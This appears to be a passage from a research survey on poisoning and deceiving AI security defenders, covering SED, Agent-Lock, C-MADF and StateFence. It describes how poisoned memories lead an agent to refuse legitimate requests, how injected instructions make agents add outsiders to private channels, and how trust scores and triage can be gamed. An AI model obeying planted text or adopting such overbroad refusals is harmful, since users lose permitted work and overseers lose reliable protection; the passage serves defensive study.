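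Keeping old data makes a baseline harder to move. Huang and colleagues report that, for one simple kind of detector that averages all its past data, the number of data points an attacker must control grows exponentially with how far the baseline must shift. But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes, which are frequent on company machines. The type of detector also matters. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found neural-network detectors for industrial plants fairly robust to gradual poisoning, although *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied corrupted training data in such plants much less than evasion.

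### Learning to block the wrong thing

Poisoning can also make a defender too strict. In the 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote signatures for new computer worms automatically, so that networks could block them before an analyst had studied them. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make such systems block legitimate traffic. One target, Autograph, first looked for machines that behaved as if infected and then derived blocking rules from their traffic. The attacker's machine scanned the network to attract suspicion, then sent packets that resembled ordinary requests to a chosen service. Autograph correctly identified the machine as hostile, but it treated these requests as signs of an attack and blocked similar ones from real users.

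Huang and colleagues describe the same mistake in spam filters. An attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words, the user correctly marks it as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail. Their remedy was to train the filter with and without each new message and exclude any message that caused substantially more errors on a test set. This rejected every attack message that used a whole dictionary of words. The filter then recognised 87 percent of spam instead of 80 percent, but 95 percent of legitimate mail instead of 98 percent.

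Language-model agents can overgeneralise in much the same way when they write down lessons. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, gave problem-solving agents cases whose solutions were correct but worked only in unusual conditions. Each case came with a warning that using another method would lead to disaster. The agents turned these cases into general rules and applied them to ordinary problems. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.9 to 28.6 percent in mathematics and from 93.1 to 69.4 percent in medicine. Checking the solutions would have found no errors, but the disasters were invented, and Wang and colleagues think that correct solutions alone would rarely have produced the rule the attacker wanted.

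Two benchmarks suggest that memory is a common weakness. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that a single poisoned observation can affect an agent's behavior in later sessions, though the effect varied greatly between memory systems. In *MemSecBench* (2026), every tested combination of agent software and language model was susceptible to at least one memory attack.

### A correctly recorded attack that produced a bad rule

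In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (November 2026), Noor and Jiang tested whether a security system that writes its own rules could make this mistake. They targeted Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) built to protect agents that use tools. After each task, a language model judge reviews everything the agent did. If it finds harm, another model writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond. Before later tasks, SED adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. In Le and colleagues' tests, SED cut the success rate of prompt injections against one agent from 49 percent to 0.42 percent.

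Noor and Jiang used a simulated workplace chat system in which an agent running on the model Nemotron could invite users and add them to channels. They planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly recorded the episode as harmful. The right lesson was to refuse membership changes when the instruction came from untrusted content. SED instead tended to learn that membership changes were unsafe in themselves.

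The researchers then froze SED's memory and gave the agent five legitimate membership and invitation requests in each of ten runs. For comparison, they ran SED with a memory that included a different injection instead of this one. The agent completed all 50 requests with the comparison memory and only 18 (36 percent) with the poisoned one. It refused at least one legitimate request in every poisoned run. Its performance on unrelated tasks didn't change, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts. A team that measured only how many attacks SED blocked would therefore have missed the drop in completed requests.

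One poisoned episode was enough, and further ones did not broaden the rule. Harmless use afterwards raised the success rate to about 60 to 65 percent. However, SED never deleted the rule, and requests to add several people at once were still affected.

Five more direct attacks on SED failed. Noor and Jiang tried to get their own text copied into a rule, bury a useful rule under other memories, and get related rules merged into an unsafe one. They also planted forged reports of harmful actions, which did not fool the judge in any of ten cases. When they divided a harmful outcome into steps that each looked harmless, the judge detected the combined harm in all three cases. This last result is encouraging because a misleading sequence can hide an intrusion in the same way. But three cases are very few, and SED's judge has a full record of the agent's actions, while a network defender has only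 partial telemetry.

The successful attack also needs an agent that obeys the planted instruction. Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b usually did, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never did in 16 attempts each, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Better agents may prevent this attack but not the more general one. The judge sometimes classed legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding an internal colleague, as harmful when no attacker was involved. An attacker who could provoke that verdict with permitted events would not need an injection. Noor and Jiang did not test this or measure how often the judge makes the mistake. SED's rules also make an agent refuse requests, so it is not yet known whether a defender that learned in the same way would isolate healthy machines.

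They did test two remedies. One, adapted from Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, shows the rule writer a similar legitimate case alongside the harmful one. The other checks each new rule before SED stores it. A model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind to see whether the rule would block them, and a program checks whether the rule takes account of who made the request. If the rule is too broad, the rule writer gets two chances to narrow it. These are the shares of legitimate requests that each agent completed:

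| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Legitimate example added | 82% | 72% |
| New rules checked for breadth | 88% | 60% |

The 52 percent comes from a separate batch of ten runs, and its difference from the earlier 36 percent could be due to chance. The gpt-oss figures cover only the two tasks that the model could normally do reliably. Both remedies helped, but the results don't show which is better. Of the 25 rules proposed during the Nemotron runs with the breadth check, 15 were already narrow enough, the rule writer narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. Even with a well-worded rule, the agent sometimes refused a request that the rule expressly allowed.

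### Earning trust and spending it

A defender can also learn which evidence to believe. Addington proposes this for Agent-Lock, a gate between a language-model agent and its containment tools. Agent-Lock keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each combination of source and field, such as the domain names in a web proxy's log. It allows a disruptive action only if the supporting evidence has a score above a threshold. Once the outcome of an action is known, it updates the score:

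- after a good outcome, new trust = (1 − r) × old trust + r
- after a bad outcome, new trust = (1 − r) × old trust

The learning rate r determines how quickly the trust score changes. Addington gives no values for r, the starting score or the threshold, so the numbers here are illustrative. If r is 0.1, the starting score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.9, the score after n good outcomes in a row is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. That gives 0.83 after 10 good outcomes, just under 0.90 after 15, and 0.907 after 16, when the source passes the threshold.

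An attacker could earn this trust by launching 16 low-effort but genuine attacks from disposable domains. The defender blocks each domain, each block proves correct, and trust in the proxy's log rises. The attacker then makes an infected machine contact a harmless domain that the company depends on, in a way that resembles the earlier attacks. The gate checks trust before the action, so it lets the defender block the domain. Trust falls to 0.82 only after the block, and six more good outcomes raise it above 0.9 again. Researchers who study reputation in networks call this an on-off attack, which *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) describes as alternating between honest behaviour that builds trust and malicious behaviour that exploits it.

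Often the attacker would not have to earn the trust, because the score belongs to the source and field rather than to whoever caused the events. A sensor that has helped to stop 16 real attacks has already passed the threshold, and its score also applies to any permitted event it records.

Addington proves a two-part lemma about the safety of this learning. The first part is that changes in trust can't lead to disruption of the most critical systems, because a separate rule blocks such actions whatever the score. This limits what an attacker can gain if the organisation has classified its systems correctly. The second part is that, for other systems, a bad outcome can only reduce the set of actions the gate allows. That is also true, but good outcomes enlarge the set, and the lemma doesn't limit how an attacker may bring them about. The attack is still possible under the assumption that an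 attacker manipulates at most one record per decision, because the attacker can build trust over many decisions with one record in each.

The lemma also treats every refusal as safe, but after the false block, the gate would refuse justified containments that relied on the same log. An attacker could exploit this by provoking one obvious mistake to discredit an accurate sensor and then starting the real intrusion. Recovery might be slow, because Agent-Lock updates trust only after allowing an action. While the gate refuses disruptive actions, the sensor can regain trust only through milder ones.

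This assumes that somebody notices the bad outcome. The theoretical model in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) uses a similar moving average, and in it undetected deception leaves the deceiver's reputation unchanged. Agent-Lock has only two labels, so it might record an unnoticed false containment as a good outcome and raise the source's trust. Addington's experiments did not cover trust learning, so its behaviour under attack is unknown.

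### Limiting what a defender learns

One defense against on-off attacks is to make trust easier to lose than to gain. *DynaTrust* (2026) does this for groups of AI agents, where one confirmed unsafe act can destroy an agent's reputation. *IPEK* (2026), designed for networks of vehicles, bases the penalty on the importance of the event, so a vehicle that lies about something critical cannot quickly rebuild its reputation with trivial reports. In the Agent-Lock example, a penalty rate of 0.5 would reduce trust from 0.907 to 0.45 after one bad outcome, and the source would need 17 good outcomes to pass the threshold again. This would still not prevent the first false containment, and it would make an honest sensor easier to discredit.

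A trust ceiling set below the threshold could stop even the first false containment. The organisation could apply one to any field that outsiders can influence, so that no record of good outcomes would let that field justify a disruptive action by itself. A ceiling above the threshold only limits how much trust an attacker can build up. With a threshold of 0.8 and no ceiling, a source with 40 good outcomes has a score of 0.993 and could support three false containments in a row before the gate blocked another. With a ceiling of 0.85, it could support only one.

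Choi and colleagues tested a comparable limit on the memories of a filter that blocks harmful requests. They let an attacker write false memories directly into its store. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the higher of the two tested, the filter wrongly refused 32.1 percent of harmless requests, up from 10.8 percent. Giving unvetted memories a tenth of the normal weight brought the figure back to 10.8 percent. But a genuine new lesson also has little effect until someone vets it. The bad rule in SED would be harder to handle, because SED wrote it through its normal process, and a vetting step that checked only the rule's source would approve it.

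Expiry dates limit how long a mistake lasts. Agent-Lock's moving average reduces the weight of old outcomes only as new ones arrive, so a source that earned a high trust score a year ago and has been silent since keeps that score. Addington recommends expiry dates for emergency rules, and the same could apply to trust scores and learned rules. But an expired rule no longer blocks the attack that prompted it, and a baseline that discards old data quickly is easier to shift. Stopping all learning also weakens the defense. When Le and colleagues froze SED's memory after the first 100 attempted attacks, it prevented 43 percent of the successes that an adaptive attacker would otherwise have had, compared with 60 percent when it kept learning.

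Review is the most direct remedy for a rule that is too broad. Addington suggests that a colleague approve each rule change and the team replay past incidents under the new rule before using it. A reviewer could easily see that a rule against membership changes applies no matter who asked for them. Replay would reveal the problem only if the archive contained legitimate membership changes, and it could easily miss work that happens once a year, such as a large migration. The replay should also run the agent with the new rule, since SED's agent sometimes refused requests that its rules allowed.

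## Weighing competing explanations before acting

Limits on learning protect a defender's later decisions, but the defender still has to work out what happened in the current incident. On the backup server, four unusual events seemed to put the probability of compromise at 86 percent. That estimate was based on only two explanations, a compromised server and ordinary work. It left out the staging hypothesis, that an attacker arranged the events to provoke or prevent a response. A defender that never considers staging will treat staged events as signs of compromise, even if it calculates the probabilities correctly.

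### Heuer's eight steps

Intelligence analysts have long dealt with opponents who plant evidence. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, gave them a procedure for comparing explanations, known as analysis of competing hypotheses. The chapter that describes it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, starts from a common mistake. Analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they find some. They overlook that most of this evidence would fit other explanations equally well. The procedure has eight steps:

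1. List every reasonable explanation before judging any of them, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should have appeared but did not.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each explanation.
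4. Reword the explanations where necessary, and set aside evidence that fits all of them.
5. Take one explanation at a time and try to disprove it.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future observations that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

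The third step depends on what Heuer calls diagnosticity, which is how well a piece of evidence separates one explanation from another. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. In the fifth step, the best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it. Counting the evidence in favour is less useful, because an analyst can find many facts to fit almost any reasonable explanation.

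Heuer also distinguishes an unproven explanation, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has evidence against it. Deception is often unproven, since a well-planned deception leaves little trace. An analyst should therefore keep it on the list of explanations until something disproves it, or at least until a systematic search has found nothing. In the sixth step, the analyst imagines planning the deception as the opponent and considers its motive, means and drawbacks. The analyst can also note in the table how easily someone could have faked each item of evidence.

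### Adapting the procedure to deception

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, worried that the procedure could make analysts easier to deceive. An analyst who asks how likely an explanation is, given the evidence, can forget to ask how often the same evidence appears when the explanation is false. Their example is krypton gas, which they describe as a by-product of uranium enrichment. Detecting it suggests a nuclear programme, but engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government could release some on purpose to frighten its neighbours.

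In Stech and Elsässer's version, the analyst estimates how likely each item of evidence would be if an explanation were true and if it were false. Heuer had suggested only the first estimate, as an optional refinement. Stech and Elsässer also add deception to the list of explanations, along with a catch-all called "Other". A program then calculates likelihood ratios for observations nobody has made yet and ranks those observations by how much each would change the conclusion, so analysts know what to look for next. The ranking includes absences, such as not seeing a ship where it should be.

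Stech and Elsässer illustrated the method with the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which American aircraft carriers ambushed a Japanese fleet and sank four carriers. Japanese planners had expected to surprise the Americans. Stech and Elsässer split this expectation into two variants, with prior probabilities of 70 and 20 percent, and assigned 9 percent to an ambush and 1 percent to "Other". After they entered the intelligence that the Japanese navy had before the battle, the probability of an ambush rose to 98 percent.

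This is weak evidence that the method works, because Stech and Elsässer chose the priors and probabilities six decades later, knowing how the battle ended. When they simply counted the items for and against each explanation, as in Heuer's original procedure, the results were close. The explanation the planners favoured had nine items for it and nine against, and the ambush had ten for and seven against. The large shift came from the numerical weights. Stech and Elsässer also mention experiments on planning and detecting deception, but the successes they describe are reconstructions of historical cases, which do not show how well analysts would do with the procedure if they did not already know the answer.

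### A third explanation for the backup server

Software can at least apply the procedure consistently. Suppose the defender considers three explanations for the four events on the backup server. An intruder may have compromised it and be stealing files. An attacker may have used a stolen account to stage the events on an otherwise healthy server, hoping to get it isolated. Or the events may be innocent. With invented priors and probabilities, Bayes' rule gives these results:

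| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the four events | Prior × probability | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 60% |
| Staging | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 30% |
| Innocent activity | 98.5% | 0.0008 | 0.000788 | 10% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of all three. Adding the staging hypothesis lowers the probability of compromise from 86 percent in the two-way calculation to 60 percent, even though the events are still 625 times as probable under compromise as under innocent activity. A defender that isolated the server would have a 40 percent chance of disconnecting a healthy machine.

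Compromise was twice as likely as staging before the events and is still twice as likely afterwards. The events made both far more likely than innocent activity, but they don't help distinguish compromise from staging. More events of the same kind would make innocent activity even less likely but leave the ratio of compromise to staging at two to one.

The calculation still assumes the four events are independent on a healthy server. If one harmless copying job could have caused them all, innocent activity would produce them with a probability of 0.1, and its share of the total probability would rise to about 93 percent. Compromise would fall to 5 percent and staging to 2 percent. The staging hypothesis therefore matters most when the defender has good reason to think somebody hostile is involved.

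The right response depends on which explanation is true. Isolating the server stops the theft if an intruder is stealing files from it. But if an attacker staged the events, isolation completes the attack, and the defender should act against the stolen account instead.

### Choosing the next query

The defender can ask another question before it acts, though some are much more useful than others. It could ask the administrator whether the copying job was planned. Suppose the probability of a "no" is 0.95 if the server is compromised or the events were staged, and 0.05 if the events were innocent. A "no" would nearly rule out innocent activity, but it would put compromise at 66 percent and staging at 33, the same two-to-one ratio as before.

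Alternatively, the defender could check network records to see how much data left the server. A thief needs to move a lot of data, and so does an honest off-site copy, but an attacker who only wants to trigger an alarm can stop after opening the connection. Suppose a large transfer has a probability of 0.9 under compromise and innocent activity, and 0.2 under staging. The two queries would then change the estimates as follows:

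| Query and answer | Compromise | Staging | Innocent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No query | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Administrator did not plan the job | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Administrator planned the job | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| Large transfer | 79% | 9% | 12% |
| Small transfer | 19% | 78% | 3% |

If the defender isolates the server whenever compromise is more likely than not, it makes the wrong choice 40 percent of the time without a query. Asking the administrator reduces this to 32 percent, and checking the transfer reduces it to 21 percent. The transfer check helps more because its result differs between compromise and staging, the two explanations the defender cannot yet tell apart.

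The value of a piece of evidence depends on which explanations the defender has considered. A defender that had not considered staging would choose the other query, which asks the administrator whether the job was planned. If innocent activity were the only alternative to compromise, a "no" would have a likelihood ratio of 19 and look like nearly conclusive evidence of an intrusion. When staging is also considered, the ratio is only about 1.3, because the administrator would not have planned a job staged by an attacker either.

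An attacker who expects the transfer check can defeat it by sending a large amount of worthless data, though this takes more effort and leaves more traces. The defender could then experiment by blocking only the backup server's connection to the new storage service and watching what happens. A thief would probably look for another way to get the files out, while an attacker who wanted the server isolated would have less reason to. Blocking one connection also does much less damage than isolating the server if the job turns out to be innocent. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a similar experiment, a Japanese feint towards New Guinea or Australia, might have revealed that the American carriers had already left the area.

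### C-MADF: a reviewer that argues against containment

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in April 2026, presents the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), which builds this kind of doubt into the defence software. The framework aims to avoid needless containment when telemetry is ambiguous or manipulated.

C-MADF first learns a causal model from old telemetry. It starts by linking every pair of variables, such as process activity and traffic volume. It then deletes the link between any two variables that are statistically independent after controlling for a few others. Where possible, it determines which variable in each remaining linked pair influences the other. The model helps the defender notice records that are inconsistent with each other, such as heavy traffic from a machine with no active processes.

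Like tamper-evident logging, this check works better against forged or altered records than against permitted events. The new task on the backup server actually read the files and opened the connection, so a staged sequence would fit the causal model. The researchers expect the model to filter out only unsophisticated manipulation, and they rely on later stages to handle causally plausible attacks.

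C-MADF next combines the causal model with a human-defined list of investigation stages to produce a map of permitted steps. A defender can move from an alert to gathering evidence and then to containment, but it cannot go straight from the alert to declaring the threat dealt with. At each point the software removes every action the map does not allow. If the causal evidence for a step is weak, C-MADF permits the step but monitors it more closely and may refer it to a person. The map guarantees an investigation, but one that collects more staged evidence could still end in false containment.

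Two reinforcement-learning policies then choose among the permitted actions. The Blue-Team policy earns rewards for stopping threats quickly, while the Red-Team policy earns them for opposing unjustified disruption and demanding more evidence. In security, "red team" normally means people who imitate attackers, but here the term refers to a sceptical reviewer. The two policies have the same design and inputs and differ only in their rewards.

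C-MADF calculates a divergence score from the distance between the two policies' preferences. If the score is too high, it suspends automatic action and refers the case to a person. It does the same if a second measure, the Explainability-Transparency Score, is too low. That score is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- clarity, which is high when a few stable features account for the recommended action
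- completeness, which is high when the training data contain many similar situations, and which also rises with the variety of actions and features involved
- confidence, which is high when the preferred action has a clear lead, its estimated value is stable and the two policies agree

None of these numbers measures whether somebody arranged the evidence. A sequence that closely imitates a familiar attack would resemble many situations in the training data, and both policies might well agree on the response. This could raise the score and make automatic containment more likely.

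### What the gating proposition and the tests establish

The paper proves that adding a gate to an existing defender cannot make it disrupt harmless activity more often, provided the gated defender takes a disruptive action only when the original would have taken it and the gate approves. If the gate stops the original from disrupting at least a share ε of all harmless cases, the false-positive rate falls by at least ε. For example, if the original disrupts 10 percent of harmless cases and the gate prevents disruption in 6 percent of harmless cases, the false-positive rate falls to 4 percent.

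This is correct, but it holds for any gate, including one that refuses at random. By the same reasoning, a gate can never increase the share of real attacks that the defender contains, and the proposition doesn't limit how many attacks the defender will miss. The researchers call the result a sanity guarantee and say it does not cover the worst case under arbitrary manipulation.

By another theorem in the paper, manipulated telemetry can raise the false-positive rate by at most *d*, the distance between ordinary and manipulated harmless records. This is the same measure that limited how well a defender could tell two situations apart. The theorem guarantees a small increase when *d* is small. But innocent activity produces the four events on the backup server on only 0.08 percent of nights, so if an attacker stages them, *d* for that night is almost 1 and the theorem allows nearly any false-positive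 rate.

The researchers tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public collection of attack and normal traffic from internet-connected devices, which its creators recorded in a laboratory. They compared it with three other detection methods:

| Method | False-positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| C-MADF | 1.8% | 96.1% |
| Hybrid Weighted-XGBoost | 8.4% | 94.1% |
| BiLSTM IDS | 9.7% | 91.5% |
| DUGAT-LSTM | 11.2% | 90.5% |

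C-MADF raised far fewer false alarms without missing more attacks. Its precision was 99.7 percent, but precision depends on how common attacks are. The published figures imply that attacks made up roughly 85 percent of the test records. If only 1 percent of records were attacks, the same error rates would give C-MADF a precision of about 35 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the best of the other three.

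Removing any one of three parts of the system greatly increased its false-positive rate, to 59.4 percent without the causal model, 21.2 percent without the Red-Team policy and 25.1 percent without the Blue-Team policy. The last result is odd, because the remaining policy had learned to oppose unjustified disruption. All three reduced versions raised more false alarms than the ordinary detection methods. The parts may have learned to depend on each other, in which case each one contributes less than these figures suggest.

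The paper defines Shadow-Jitter, a manipulation of telemetry and historical data, and according to a caption, C-MADF withstands it. But all the reported measurements come from the ordinary test data, not from staged sequences. The 1.8 percent is therefore evidence that C-MADF handles natural ambiguity well, but not that it can handle ambiguity an attacker creates on purpose.

### When to commit to one explanation

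C-MADF checks whether two policies agree on an action, but they could agree for different reasons, or while a third explanation is still plausible. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding when one explanation is good enough to act on. Abduction is reasoning from observations to the explanation that would best account for them.

Each candidate explanation in this method is a set of factors, such as "the intruder wants money" or "the intruder is imitating another group". The method scores how well the factors fit the observations, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well they fit each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. It combines them as

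score = fit × (1 + η × coherence) / (1 + η),

where η, between 0 and 1, sets how much coherence counts. The system may commit to an explanation only if its score reaches a threshold and it also leads every plausible, incompatible rival by a minimum margin. Both the threshold and the margin should be higher when a mistake would cost more.

Pareschi works through an invented intrusion that starts with a compromised software update. The intruder waits about ninety days, steals credentials, moves around using legitimate tools and sends data out during routine backups. A language model proposed three explanations. With η at 0.3, organised crime scored 0.832, a patient state espionage operation scored 0.812, and a state imitating criminals scored 0.799. All three passed the threshold of 0.75, but the system suspended judgement because the leader was only 0.020 ahead and the rule required a lead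 of 0.10.

It also reported what evidence would decide between the explanations. Keeping access without trying to profit from it would favour the two espionage explanations, and independent evidence of imitation would separate those two. In a parallel example about an epidemic, the system recommends measures that make sense under every remaining explanation and postpones the rest. On the backup server, such measures would include blocking the new connection and increasing the level of logging. Heuer's procedure lets the analyst decide when to stop investigating, so an explicit stopping rule is a real addition for software that acts by itself.

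The scores come mostly from comparing the wording of the factors with that of the observations, and they are not probabilities. Pareschi acknowledges that this comparison could not separate espionage from crime for profit. People set the margin and the threshold and judged which explanations are incompatible. Both of Pareschi's examples end in suspended judgement, so it is unclear how often the rule would let a defender act.

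Pareschi also considers how an attacker could exploit the method. The attacker might imitate another group or keep several explanations plausible so that the defender never commits. Most seriously, the attacker might strengthen one false explanation until it passes both the threshold and the margin. An intruder who is already copying files would benefit from keeping the defender undecided, so a defender that suspends judgement also needs a time limit and interim measures that slow the theft.

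Pareschi distinguishes new techniques from new combinations of familiar techniques, and argues that a new combination should make a defender suspicious even when the leading explanation scores well. A staged sequence may combine familiar events in an unfamiliar way. To detect this, a defender would need a catalogue of how past attackers combined their techniques, which Pareschi leaves to future work.

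### Setting a prior for staging

The 0.5 percent prior for staging was invented, and a real SOC would have little to base one on. Its archive may record a successful provocation as a false alarm, or even as a correct containment. The estimate depends heavily on this number. The next table keeps the prior for compromise at 1 percent and changes only the prior for staging:

| Prior for staging | Compromise after the four events | Staging after the four events |
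|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 30% |
| 1% | 46% | 46% |
| 2% | 32% | 63% |

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes models of security in which defenders hold beliefs about the attacker's type and update them as they observe the attacker's actions. These models generally assume that all players share a prior distribution over attacker types. This simplifies the mathematics, but the SOC lacks that prior, and game theory does not supply it.

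A defender can instead check whether its decision changes across a plausible range of priors. As the prior rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, the probability of compromise falls from 80 to 32 percent. The transfer check would make the choice of prior matter less. The probability of compromise would lie between 63 and 85 percent after a large transfer, and between 6 and 51 percent after a small one. A good query can therefore be more useful than a long debate about the prior.

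Raising the prior for staging as a precaution can lead the defender to dismiss a real theft. Stech and Elsässer list a tactic called the double play, in which the deceiver hints at the truth so suspiciously that the observer rejects it. An intruder could use it by making a real theft look like a clumsy provocation. If the defender learns its prior from experience, the intruder could also stage several obvious provocations to raise it, then steal the files. At a prior of 2 percent, the defender would consider the real theft twice as likely to be staged as genuine.

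### When the true explanation is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations being compared, even if none of them is true. Heuer notes that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Language models may generate more, but Pareschi warns that a suspended judgement shows only that none of the proposed explanations stood out, not that the right one was among them.

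The defender's list of explanations for the events on the backup server might omit a test by people the company sometimes hires to imitate an intruder. If a test had the same prior probability as staging and were just as likely to produce the four events, including it would lower the probability of compromise from 60 to 46 percent, so a defender that left it out would be too confident that the server was compromised.

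A defender can also consider too many explanations. Each new one that predicts the events lowers the probability of compromise, so a defender that invents enough of them will never act. Each explanation needs a prior that someone can justify, for instance from the number of security tests the company ordered last year. The "Other" category is a useful reminder that the list may be incomplete, but it is hard to say how probable any evidence would be under an explanation nobody has described.

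### Reviewers who read the same evidence

A second opinion is less useful when both reviewers rely on records shaped by the same attacker. The C-MADF paper acknowledges that its two policies may share blind spots, in which case they would agree on a mistake and the divergence score would stay low. It recommends training the policies to differ and building them on different kinds of model.

That would help with a quirk of one model, but much less with misleading evidence, which also fooled the reviewing model in Hu and colleagues' experiments. On the backup server, compromise would remain twice as likely as staging however long a sceptical reviewer examined the same four records. The reviewer would need a record that the attacker could not have produced, or at least the authority to look for one.

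## Checking the origin and independence of evidence

A defender looking for a record that the attacker could not have produced has to know who could have written each part of the records it reads. A single log entry often combines information from several sources. When someone downloads a file from a cloud storage service, the provider's software determines the time and account itself, but it copies the downloading program's name from what that program sent.

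### Who could have written each field

Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, apply this distinction to Amazon's cloud logs. They set up a decoy, a storage area full of tempting but fake files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. When someone opens it, a language-model agent investigates. They divide the log's fields into those the provider derives from the authenticated request and those supplied by the client, the program that makes the request. The first two columns of this table follow their division, and the third adds what an attacker with a stolen account can still decide:

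| Field | Who determines it | What the attacker still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Provider | When to act |
| Source address | Provider | Which machine to act from |
| Access key and account | Provider | Which stolen credentials to use |
| Storage area and type of action | Provider | What to open, copy or delete |
| Error code | Provider | Whether to try something forbidden |
| File name | Client | The text itself |
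| Name of the client program | Client | The text itself |

The agent's software groups events into sessions by address, access key, account and storage area, all of which the provider determines. Attackers therefore can't make their activity look like several unrelated incidents by changing the text they send, but they can by changing how they act. The system closes a session after 15 minutes without activity. In one of ten test scenarios, the simulated attacker listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then retrieved one, so the system reported two separate incidents. It reconstructed the other nine completely, according to the researchers' own scoring.

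Most of the protection against planted text exists only as a design. In Manivannan and Alharthi's design, software shortens client-supplied text, neutralises special characters and marks the text as data before the model reads it. Their prototype does none of this, and they did not test it with planted text.

A defender can label the fields of other logs in the same way. Pandey and Bhujang list other fields that an outsider can write, including email headers, the domain names in lookup records and the contents of submitted web forms. Some fields are harder to label because whether an intruder can change them depends on who controls the machine. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents*, the time in a cloud record comes from the host that provides the service, which an intruder in a customer's account does not control. On an ordinary server, an intruder with administrator rights may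 be able to change the clock.

Labels help only if they limit what a field can establish. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a safety system for robots controlled by a language model, in which a policy lists the sources that may set each value. Text that the robot's camera reads can count as an observation, but only an operator or supervisor may set the robot's destination. A defender could treat approvals similarly. If only the company's change-management system could mark a scheduled task as approved, an intruder would gain nothing by writing "approved" in the task's description. The intruder also couldn't improve the label by building up a good record, as an attacker could with Agent-Lock's trust scores.

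### Authentic records of staged events

Labels help much less against an attacker who needs only true records. If an attacker uses a stolen account to stage the four events on the backup server, the account, times and actions in the log are all correct, and the attacker wrote none of those fields. *AuthGuard-R* notes that a label records where a value entered the system, not whether it is correct, but here the values mislead the defender even though they are correct.

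An attacker could also use staging to make the decoy harm its owner. Manivannan and Alharthi treat any access to the decoy as suspicious, and they suggest that the agent's findings could one day trigger automatic responses, such as revoking the access key involved. An attacker who had stolen a payment system's key could use it to open the decoy and get the key revoked. Revoking a stolen key would be defensible, but it would stop payments at a time the attacker chose. Replacing the key in a planned way might remove the attacker with far less disruption.

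Labels do make this kind of manipulation more expensive, because an attacker who can't rely on written claims has to carry out real actions.

### StateFence: a separate treatment for each decision

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, combine labels of this kind with protection for the decisions that planted text could corrupt. Their system protects four:

- the severity that an agent assigns to an alert during triage
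- the account of the incident in a summary
- the actions that the agent recommends
- the list of indicators of compromise, such as hostile addresses, which other tools then search for

StateFence processes evidence differently for each task, and the software selects the method before the model runs. For summaries and recommendations, StateFence deletes lines that look like instructions and passes on the rest as facts, each with its source and trust level. The same filter would damage the list of indicators, because the agent may need to find a suspicious string that the filter would delete, so for that task StateFence first copies possible indicators from the original evidence.

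Treating indicators separately makes a large difference. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares applied the summary filter to indicators, the four models they tested found only 51 to 75 percent of them, compared with about 94 to 98 percent under the correct treatment. Every model did better with no defence than with the wrong filter.

In triage, the model chooses a severity and fixed rules can then overrule it. Each model judged 64 attacked cases, with text planted in alerts, logs, tickets, retrieved documents or stored notes. Some of the planted text gave direct commands, and some consisted of fragments spread over several records. The table shows how often the models assigned the wrong severity, and how often they did so after getting the clean version of the case right:

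| Model | Wrong, no defence | Wrong, StateFence | Right when clean but wrong under attack, no defence | Right when clean but wrong under attack, StateFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.12% | 12.50% | 21.88% | 4.69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.38% | 10.94% | 18.75% | 1.56% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.25% | 9.38% | 25.00% | 4.69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.56% | 4.69% | 25.00% | 6.25% |

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares call the first measure attack success, but it counts every wrong answer on an attacked case, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks seem to explain only about 22 of the 53 percentage points. The rest were apparently ordinary mistakes, and StateFence corrected most of those too. This split is approximate because the two measures do not seem to come from the same runs. For Qwen3-32B with StateFence, the second measure is higher than the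 first, which would otherwise be impossible.

The researchers also built cases from public logs and product documentation. In these cases, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 8.59 percent of the time with StateFence, compared with 13.28 percent with the best of three general-purpose filters. The researchers give no figure for GPT-5.4 without a defence, so it is unclear how much StateFence reduced the success rate.

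### What the hand-written rules cover

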